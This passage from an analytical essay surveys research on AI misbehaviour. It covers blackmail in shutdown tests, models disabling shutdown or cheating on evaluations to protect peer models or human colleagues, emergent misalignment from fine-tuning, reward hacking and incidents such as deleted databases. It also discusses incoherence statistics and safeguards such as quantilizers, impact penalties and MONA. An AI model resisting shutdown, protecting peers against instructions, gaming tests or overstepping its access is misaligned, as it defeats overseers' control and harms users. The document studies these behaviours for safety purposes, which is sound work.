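A score of zero on this test doesn't settle whether the model had wanted to survive, because a model with no wish to survive and a model with firm scruples about how to survive would both score zero. In one run after the advice training, the model still listed blackmail among its options, then rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. In terms of the earlier inequality, the training seems to have raised C, the weight of the considerations against acting.

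Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Haiku 4.5 and all later Claude models have never blackmailed in the test. This is less impressive for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and blackmailed at a rate near zero, but in situations very different from the test it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

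Models trained after June 2025 may also have seen descriptions of the test in their training data, so Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on older models. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack. Anthropic has since reported that agents in other simulated workplaces altered records and hid a change to code.

### Models that protect other models

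In the version of the blackmail test with an identical successor, misbehaving did not advance the company's goals. In a 2026 study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, misbehaving directly prevented the model from doing its job. Potter and colleagues placed models in a fictional AI company, where each had to evaluate another model or manage files that included the other model's weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The tested model learned about its past dealings with this peer, but nobody told it to protect anything.

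All eight models in the published study protected their peers to some extent, including peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they did so more often when the peer had been a good colleague. Kahn reported that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials with such a peer.

Protecting the peer made the model less likely to complete the assignment properly, so p₁ was lower than p₀ in the earlier inequality. The prompts also didn't stress the task's importance, so Google DeepMind's explanation for many earlier cases of shutdown resistance doesn't apply.

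Potter and colleagues conclude that models can pursue "unassigned goals". They are more careful about the word "peer-preservation" when discussing the study in Berkeley RDI's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), where they call it a purely descriptive label that implies no genuine intent. In the same item, however, they write that models can spontaneously develop their own goals. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because saying that a model has a goal explains its behaviour as well as describing it, and so needs evidence of intent.

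The team doesn't claim to know the cause. Its candidates include role-play, patterns copied from training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motivation to preserve the peer. The harm explanation fits Claude Haiku 4.5 fairly well, because it usually refused openly to do the work instead of cheating, calling the peer's shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. The other models tended to act covertly, which an aversion to harm doesn't explain by itself.

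### The same protection for a human colleague

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that models protect their peers and usually protect good ones more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20 points. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, it also got different results, possibly because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% figure may therefore describe an earlier version.

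The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, the rate of misbehaviour didn't differ significantly between the human and AI versions. This is good evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs. An overly broad aversion to harm would explain the misbehaviour in both versions, and so would a tendency to be lenient with colleagues, which a model could learn from writing about office life.

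*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) presents blackmail and the protection of peers as successive stages of "preservation-oriented" misalignment. This grouping looks less natural given that the same models act to save a human colleague's job about as often, which has little to do with preserving AI systems.

A scope error is unlikely to explain the behaviour of at least one model, Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the cases where it protected a peer, its chain of thought included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification, according to another model that classified the transcripts. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to protect a peer, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less likely to. If all three shared a goal of protecting peers, one might expect more reasoning to help each of them pursue it, unless it also led some of them to consider the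 rules.

Parts of the setup invite role-play. The model is shown a trust score for how well it and the peer have worked together, which is 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer. The score has no bearing on the assigned work, but a reader of fiction would expect such a detail to matter later. Kahn also reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when a peer was present, but only 1% when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning mentioned that its own shutdown would leave the peer without a partner. A final goal of staying in operation shouldn't depend on whether a peer is present. Either the models valued their own survival for the peer's sake, or they were role-playing and a second character made for a better story.

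However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also often protected peers when Potter and colleagues ran the scenario in software that companies use to build real agents. So the behaviour doesn't depend on a laboratory's own tools, though the company and the threatened peer were still fictional.

A trained habit of cooperation best explained why the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face helped their peers. Those peers had often asked for help, but no peer asked in these experiments, so a habit of complying with other agents is a less plausible explanation here. The models might still have a broader disposition to side with whoever they work with.

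One way to test for a real goal would be to tell the model that a second copy of the peer will keep running elsewhere. A model that wanted the peer to survive would then have no reason to cheat. If it still cheated, it would more likely be acting out of habit or playing the role of a loyal colleague. The equivalent for the human employee would be a guaranteed job in another department.

### A hostile character learned from insecure code

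The blackmail and peer experiments both put a model in a suggestive situation, but emergent misalignment appears without one. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models, which means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. In the examples, users asked for programming help and the assistant replied with code that contained security holes. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming.

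*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the controls. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. Since the educational code was also insecure, the vulnerabilities themselves apparently mattered less than what they implied about whoever had put them there.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training on correct advice had no such effect. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. They deliberately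 didn't count a wish for more power alone, so their scores don't measure power-seeking.

To look for the cause, the researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks this activity into about 2.1 million features. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". When they increased this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Reducing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

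Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens those most likely to produce the new examples. Suppose the odds that the model writes as a malicious character are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that such a character would put a security hole in an unsuspecting user's program 90% of the time, and a careful assistant 5% of the time. If fine-tuning worked like Bayesian updating, each insecure example would multiply the odds by

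0.90 / 0.05 = 18

After three examples, the odds would be almost 6 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. But if the user wants insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, so each example leaves the odds about the same. The numbers are invented and real fine-tuning is more complicated, but the calculation shows how the educational control could work. It doesn't explain why the model becomes malicious rather than merely incompetent, since an incompetent programmer would leave the same security holes.

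### Character, habit or weakened safety training

The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". On this view, the training weakens the restraints on the model more than it strengthens a bad character.

Wang and colleagues have evidence that the loss of safety training is not a complete explanation. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas, and showed no general malice. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. It had no safety training to lose, so the fine-tuning must have added or strengthened something.

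Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. The only training signal was a score that rewarded wrong answers, so the model had no malicious text to copy, yet it became increasingly misaligned. In its chain of thought, it sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona, using that term. Because a score carries very little information, Wang and colleagues infer that the training drew on a character the model could already represent.

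The misalignment was also easy to remove. After a model had learned from insecure code, training it on a small number of correct examples nearly eliminated the misalignment within 35 steps, even when the examples were health advice. The model that received health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than one that received correct code. Training can therefore remove most of the general hostility while leaving some of the coding habit, which would be surprising if the hostility were just the habit spreading to new subjects.

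The results fit less well with a final goal of harming people. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it give more false information, although strengthening a feature linked to satire did. An agent that aimed to harm its users would presumably both recommend illegal acts and give false information. The kind of misbehaviour also varied with the kind of bad examples used in training. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. This looks more like a set of related characters than one agent choosing different means to a single aim.

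Few developers would train a product on deliberately insecure code, but many train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and models can learn to cheat on those tests. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to reward hack on real coding tasks, it didn't become broadly misaligned, scoring 0% on their main test of misalignment. But it became more deceptive, made things up more often and sabotaged oversight more often, and the toxic persona feature became more active. Training on narrow tasks can therefore leave a model with tendencies that serve no purpose in its later tasks. This may explain some overreach by coding agents, though nobody has traced any of the incidents in earlier sections to it.

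The toxic persona feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's rules), particularly those that ask the model to adopt a persona. A prompt and fine-tuning can apparently bring out the same character. The difference between playing a character and having learned it may then mostly be what brings it out and how long it lasts, since only fine-tuning carries the character over to new conversations.

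This suggests a more direct test of the blackmail and peer experiments than reading what the models wrote. An investigator with access to a model's internal activity could check whether features for villains and fiction activate just before it blackmails or protects a peer, then suppress them and run the scenario again. If the blackmail stopped while the model could still do its ordinary work, the model had probably been playing a villain. If the blackmail continued without those features and stopped only when the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in service, a final goal of survival would be a much better explanation.

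## Errors without a consistent goal: the "Hot Mess" study

A goal of survival, a learned character or a familiar role would tend to push a model the same way each time a situation came up. Some misbehaviour may have no such consistent cause. An agent might delete a database in one run and repair it in the next, given the same starting point and instructions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They asked how much of models' error comes from consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and how much comes from being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal.

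### Bias, variance and incoherence

The study uses a standard tool from statistics. An experimenter gives a model the same task many times and compares the results with the right answer. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right answer, and variance is how widely the individual results scatter around that average. When errors are squared distances,

error = bias² + variance

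The study defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by retraining a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling of its answers and, on some tasks, the worked examples in its prompt.

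Suppose two coding agents each write a program that has to pass ten tests, and each fails two of the ten on every attempt. The steady agent always fails the same two tests, and the erratic agent fails a random pair. The study scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so for a test that an agent fails with probability q,

bias² = q², variance = q × (1 − q), error = q

For the steady agent, q is 1 on two tests and 0 on the other eight. For the erratic agent, it is 0.2 on all ten. Averaged over the tests, this gives:

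| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Both agents are wrong equally often. A programmer could fix the steady agent's two faults once and be finished, but the erratic agent's next program will probably have different faults.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

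The clearest result is that more of the models' error came from variance on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

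Oddly, raising a model's reasoning budget through the provider's settings slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models detect and correct their mistakes. When the budget is fixed, an unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has already gone wrong.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the length result could come from the questions rather than the models. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the answer choices than a short one can, so longer attempts would end in more varied answers no matter who was reasoning. This is a fair objection to any claim about what long reasoning does to a model. It matters less for predicting how agents will fail on long tasks, since those tasks presumably also offer many plausible routes to a wrong result.

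The results on model size are weaker. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Incoherence can rise even as a model improves. For example, if bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.20 to 0.07, but incoherence rises from 50% to 71%.

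The researchers found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models and, less consistently, in Meta's Llama 3. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

Sonnet 4's answers to a question about being disconnected bear on the survival motives from the previous section. The model switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues picked this question because its variance was among the highest, so it isn't typical. But a model with a settled wish to stay in operation should have answered more consistently, unless it was hiding that wish. A model's questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can edit a shutdown script.

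### Models trained to imitate an optimiser

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal has learned how to pursue goals before learning the right one. To see which comes first in a simple case, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. The steepest direction curved 50 times as sharply as the shallowest, so the landscape resembled a long, narrow valley.

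The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They learned to predict each next step from the current position, using 18,000 of the optimiser's paths, with another 2,000 held back for checking. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger models' endpoints were centred fairly well on b but still scattered around it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

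RobertM, a critic whose broader objections appear below, replied that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a wrong goal. The researchers said they found this distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can itself make a model tend to behave in a certain way. But the critic has a point. A small model that keeps ending up in the wrong place because its steps are poor isn't aiming for that place, so the fall in bias may only show that larger models take better steps. The models also always produced their most likely output, so the variance here apparently came from the different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at the same task, as in the other experiments.

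The optimiser also had only one goal for the models to learn, and it was the intended one. In practice, the objective used in training can differ from what the developers want. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + departure of that objective from the intended one

The "Hot Mess" study suggests that the second part, the error from a badly specified training objective, was negligible in its tasks. It predicts that this part will dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because a more capable model will follow the flawed objective more exactly. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had this kind of problem, since they aimed at what they thought the scorer would accept. The study therefore gives little reason to expect reward hacking to fade into random error.

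### Averaging several attempts

Variance is easier to remove than bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in a group, while bias stayed the same. For the erratic agent, averaging four results would cut variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and incoherence from 80% to 50%. Averaging sixteen would cut incoherence to 20%, but bias² would remain at 0.04.

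An agent that acts in the world rarely gets this benefit. PocketOS could not average the run that deleted its data with other runs in which the agent might have stopped to ask. A developer could still have an agent propose its next command several times and run the command only if the proposals agreed. This would prevent many erratic deletions, but not a deletion that the agent proposed every time.

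### What the critics dispute

Much of the argument about the study concerns the word "incoherent". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper takes advantage of the word's everyday meaning. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled or defeats its own purposes, but the study measures only whether errors differ between attempts, so a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. Replying under the post, the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

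They also acknowledged that they had not measured whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with one another. This is a serious gap for agents. An agent might pick up a harmful aim by chance in one run out of twenty and pursue it until the run ends. Its errors would vary between runs, but within that run it would pursue its aim as consistently as a scheming agent would. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept treating the internet as simulated through much of its long run.

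A commenter who defended the study argued that a capable system couldn't easily draw its goals at random, because it might draw a different one tomorrow and undo today's work. That may be true of a system that works for months and remembers little. But a task-scoped agent often finishes within hours and can still read its earlier reasoning, which can keep it pursuing whatever goal it started with.

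RobertM's other main complaint was about the blog post accompanying the paper. The post presented the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. It gave the hypothetical example of an AI that causes a nuclear meltdown because it gets distracted by French poetry. RobertM thought the experiments could not support conclusions about superintelligent systems. One of the researchers apologised for the post, calling parts of it sloppy, and Hägele and colleagues revised it. The revised post calls the results "a piece of evidence" and describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

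The same researcher defended the paper itself, noting that two of its three comparisons show incoherence clearly rising with intelligence. However, one is the experiment with small imitation optimisers, and the other is a 2023 survey of only 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions, five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Only the third comparison measures the errors of real language models, and its results are mixed. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim about size, but a good deal to the claim about length.

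RobertM also questioned how reassuring high incoherence would be. Almost all the error of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is variance, but RobertM asked whether that means the model won't pursue goals contrary to people's interests. The researcher answered that this would still be a much better position, because a wrong goal in one run would not carry over to other copies of the model or to later times. Suppose a harmful project needs ten separate runs to push in the same direction, and each independently does so with probability 1/2. All ten will do so with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, whereas a model that always pushed that way would certainly succeed. The answer is convincing for harm that requires many runs to cooperate, but not for harm that a single run can cause, such as deleting a database.

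Variance also combines failures with different causes. Over a long run, an agent may lose track of a limit it read at the start. Mythos 5 may have done so, since a reminder of its scope lost much of its effect within three turns. An agent may also act without looking up something it could easily have checked, as the PocketOS agent did when it guessed which data it was deleting. Repeating the limit just before a risky action would help with forgetting, and a compulsory check would help with guessing, but a developer can't tell from an incoherence score which of them to add. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an open problem.

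### Motives that show in only some runs

High variance doesn't rule out a motive. If an evaluator records only whether an agent committed a forbidden act, and it did so in a share q of its runs, the formulas above give

incoherence = variance / error = q × (1 − q) / q = 1 − q

Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the type checker in 13% of its runs, so its incoherence is 87%. Yet the bypassing probably had a motive, since it became rarer when there was less work to avoid. For a yes-or-no act like this, incoherence is one minus the rate of misbehaviour, so an investigator who has measured that rate by repeating the run learns nothing more from calculating incoherence.

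An agent may act on a motive in only some runs because the reasons for and against doing so are nearly balanced. When the benefit of extra access is about equal to C, the weight of everything that counts against taking it, a small difference in the agent's reasoning can change its decision.

Variation can also serve a goal. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors soon loses, and a commenter under RobertM's post pointed out that optimal play in many games involves randomising. One aim can lead to many actions. Claude Opus 4 resisted in several ways when a critic rewrote the blackmail scenario as an ordinary change of supplier. Someone who counted each action separately would find more variation than someone who grouped them as attempts to stop the change.

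RobertM also objected that the study rules out deceptive schemers by assumption. The researchers replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. But the bias would appear only if the test included an opportunity to misbehave that the schemer would take. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested would make only ordinary errors during the test.

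High variance is still some evidence against a strong motive. The commenter who defended the study argued that a competent agent with a wrong goal would usually see the best way to achieve it and do that every time. This argument is persuasive when the gain is large and obvious to the agent. It is less persuasive for most of the overreach in earlier sections, where the gain was often modest and agents sometimes had scruples.

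### Consistent errors without a motive

A thermostat mounted above a radiator will switch the heating off every day while the rest of the room is still cold. Its error has almost no variance, but that doesn't show that it has a goal of keeping people cold.

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), the essay that introduced the survey and inspired the later study, placed a thermostat among the most coherent entities. A commenter objected that a simple response to a stimulus looks like pursuing a goal only in a narrow range of situations. If someone opens a window, for example, the thermostat can turn the heating up but can't close the window. The CoinRun agent also behaved consistently, whether it had a goal or only a habit.

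A language model's scope errors can be just as regular. If the instructions are misleading in the same way every time, the model may misread them every time. Low variance therefore rules out chance but few other explanations.

### When a goal is worth attributing

Some researchers think their field attributes goals to models too readily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and stories like this raised great hopes. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs asking for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

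Summerfield and colleagues at AISI see similar faults in studies of scheming, which they say rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have unclear theories, and use language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. For example, GPT-4 became famous for deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Fewer people know that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and some may just have been bad moves.

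They compare such cases to a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, so an observer needs to look for a pattern. Even a pattern wouldn't prove cheating, because the player might have poor eyesight. It would help to check whether the bad calls nearly always favoured the player and became more common on important points. Similarly, researchers can vary the benefit to an AI agent and see whether its behaviour changes.

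They argue that models in shutdown experiments receive conflicting instructions when told both to finish their task and to allow a shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another was better, might be similarly inconsistent, and this wouldn't be considered a threat to humanity. Testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario would be a useful control. But conflicting instructions don't explain all of Palisade's later results. Grok 4 still interfered with shutdown in most runs after Palisade had told it how to resolve the conflict, though it may have interpreted the task as a puzzle.

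Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly on stage doesn't necessarily want to hurt anyone, and the performance doesn't predict what the actor will do at home. The comparison fits models that blackmail people in obviously dramatic scenarios. It fits less well when fine-tuning has given a model a hostile character that carries over into new conversations, because that model may stay in character while it does real work.

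The actor example also suggests when attributing a goal would be justified. If the gangster's ruthlessness did predict the actor's conduct at home, people would be right to take it seriously. Summerfield and colleagues concede that it may be reasonable to treat behaviour that looks intentional as coming from intentions. Someone who defends attributing goals to models can build on this concession by arguing that a goal is worth attributing when it predicts what a model will do in new situations better than other explanations do, whether or not the model has anything like a human desire.

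If the billing agent from the opening section is trying to get the test to pass, we would expect it to leave the administrator's password alone when the practice database works, look for another credential when the password file is missing, and ask the user when asking is quicker. We would not expect any of this from a mere habit of opening configuration files. If the agent did all three, it would be useful to say that it opened the file in order to pass the test. Saying that the thermostat wants a warm room, by contrast, doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from a description of its switch.

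## Limiting the goal and limiting the access

If an agent oversteps its task because doing so is useful, its developers can try to make overstepping less useful. They can change the goal so that extra access adds little to it, or restrict access so that attempts to get more rarely succeed. Researchers have studied changes to the goal mostly in theory and in small experiments, while restricting access is an ordinary part of computer security.

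### Accepting a good enough plan

A coffee robot that maximises its chance of success has some reason to take the key to its off switch, even if it has only one cup to deliver. Satisficing removes this reason. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that reaches a set threshold, say a 0.95 chance of delivering the coffee, and has no preference among the plans that reach it.

*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy paper, illustrates the idea with the sale of a house. An optimiser chooses the best possible price, while a satisficer stops looking once an offer is good enough. Some sellers stop early only because their time is worth more than a slightly better offer. A genuine satisficer would stop even if the time saved had no other use. The difference matters for software because an agent that stops only to save effort will keep looking whenever looking takes little effort, and it can search a disk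 in seconds.

Even genuine satisficing doesn't exclude extreme plans. Fetching the coffee in the ordinary way and taking the key first both reach the 0.95 threshold, so the robot is indifferent between them. Its choice depends on something other than the goal, such as which plan it generates first. If training has made it quick to generate plans that involve keys, it will take the key out of habit.

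The threshold helps least when the permitted way of doing the task has failed. When the billing agent can't connect to the practice database, the only plans that meet the threshold may be those that use the administrator's password. The company could lower the threshold so that reporting that the database is down also meets it, but then the agent could send the same report for tasks it could have finished.

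*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, points out that a satisficer might also build a maximiser, because handing the work to something that pursues the goal without limit is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A coding agent could do a crude version of this by writing a script that tries every password on the disk until one works.

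### Choosing among ordinary actions

In a 2016 paper announced in the MIRI post, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed a more careful kind of satisficing. Her agent, a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people do when given the same task. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction q (the best tenth if q is 0.1), and picks one of them at random.

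This puts a limit on how much harm the agent can be expected to do, and the proof is short. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer never takes the actions it has discarded. The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. (An action on the borderline may get less.) For every action, therefore,

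Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

Suppose q = 0.1 and people take some harmful action once in 10,000 tasks. The quantilizer then takes it at most 10 times as often, or once in 1,000 tasks. A maximiser that ranked the action first would take it every time. Lowering q weakens this limit. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer could take the action once in 100 tasks, and with q = 0.0001 it could take it every time, as the maximiser does.

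The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the limit holds even if the goal behind the ranking is badly wrong. But the limit depends entirely on D. If engineers who face a refused connection open a password file one time in 20, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so half the time. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid handing its work to a maximiser if such delegation would be bizarre under D, but running an automated search is not unusual for a programmer.

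The same factor also limits a quantilizer's usefulness. If one ordinary attempt in 1,000 solves a task, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most 1% of the time. This is a drawback for the many customers who want an agent to do work that people seldom manage.

Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a similar problem arises for an agent that works in many steps. If it chooses each step separately, the factor 1/q applies each time, so a sequence of n steps can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as usual. With q = 0.1, four steps can make a sequence that ordinarily has a 1 in 10,000 chance nearly certain. Those steps could be searching a disk, opening a file, copying a password and connecting to a database, each fairly normal on its own. To keep the original limit, the agent would have to choose whole plans at once, but a coding agent can rarely plan a whole repair before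 it has seen the code.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simple games where the agent received a misleading score. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. A standard reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the reinforcement learner on what the designer wanted in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

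Carey also proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only when the score may leave out harms but doesn't leave out large benefits. If the score may understate how well an agent is doing, either imitation or ordinary maximising gives a better guarantee. Overreach seems more likely to fall under the first case, because a test of whether the billing software works would leave out the harm of reading customers' records.

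### Charging for changes in what the agent could do

Quantilizing makes unusual actions unlikely. Another approach, an impact penalty, reduces the agent's reward for actions with large consequences. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures those consequences by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals, which makes the penalty close to one on changes in power.

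The designer gives the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each auxiliary function i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could go on to earn under it after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

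where λ sets how cautious the agent should be. Suppose the billing agent has three auxiliary goals, on which it could earn 10, 10 and 20 if it did nothing. With the administrator's password it could earn 16, 14 and 30. The changes add up to 20, which is half of the scale, 40. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, taking the password costs about 0.34, where finishing the task is worth 1. In the inequality from the coffee robot, this is an addition to C, the cost of taking the extra access.

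That is enough to deter an agent with a working practice database, which might gain 0.08 from the password, but not an agent that has no other way to finish, which gains nearly 1. Raising λ above 2 would deter both. But in the small grid worlds where Turner and colleagues tested the method, the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn anything on the auxiliary goals, and the penalty for this outweighed the reward.

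The penalty counts increases in what the agent can achieve as well as decreases. Penalising only decreases would leave an agent free to hide from somebody who was about to switch it off, because staying on increases what it can achieve. The penalty also depends on what the designer compares the result with. For example, a robot might be rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the comparison is with a world where the robot had never acted, the robot can cancel the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive.

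The agents learned to avoid side effects that nobody had described to them, such as pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of. Five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce this behaviour, which suggests that actions with large side effects tend to affect many goals at once.

But the simplest version of the method failed the test most relevant to shutdown. The agent would be switched off unless it disabled the off switch within two steps. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately makes this goal worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 on a scale of 249, or less than 0.3% of the reward for reaching the goal once λ is applied. If the comparison had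 been with being shut down, the change would have been 250. One solution is to predict several steps ahead and compare a future in which the agent acts once and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing throughout. This requires a good model of the world, which is easier to build for a grid world than for the internet.

Someone also has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust it while the system is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is useful for frequent, small mistakes, but less useful for deletions, since a single one can do serious harm.

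A penalty on power also differs from a penalty on breaking rules. An agent that asks for a working login and receives one is penalised for the increase in what it can do, just as an agent that takes a password without permission is. An agent that reads a stranger's medical record without permission may receive almost no penalty, because the record adds little to what it can do.

### Training without rewards for later success

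In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for whatever reward follows it. An agent can therefore learn an early step whose only purpose is to make cheating possible later. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to remove this incentive with a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, described by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. An ordinary learner maximises

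reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

while an agent trained with MONA maximises

reward now + approval now

This sets the discount rate γ to zero. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, so the agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. The overseer must not base the estimate on what the action actually led to.

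If an agent spent part of a run mining cryptocurrency, as in the Alibaba case, ordinary training could reward the mining just because the agent's code later passed its tests. Under MONA, the reward for that part of the run would depend only on an overseer's judgement of the mining.

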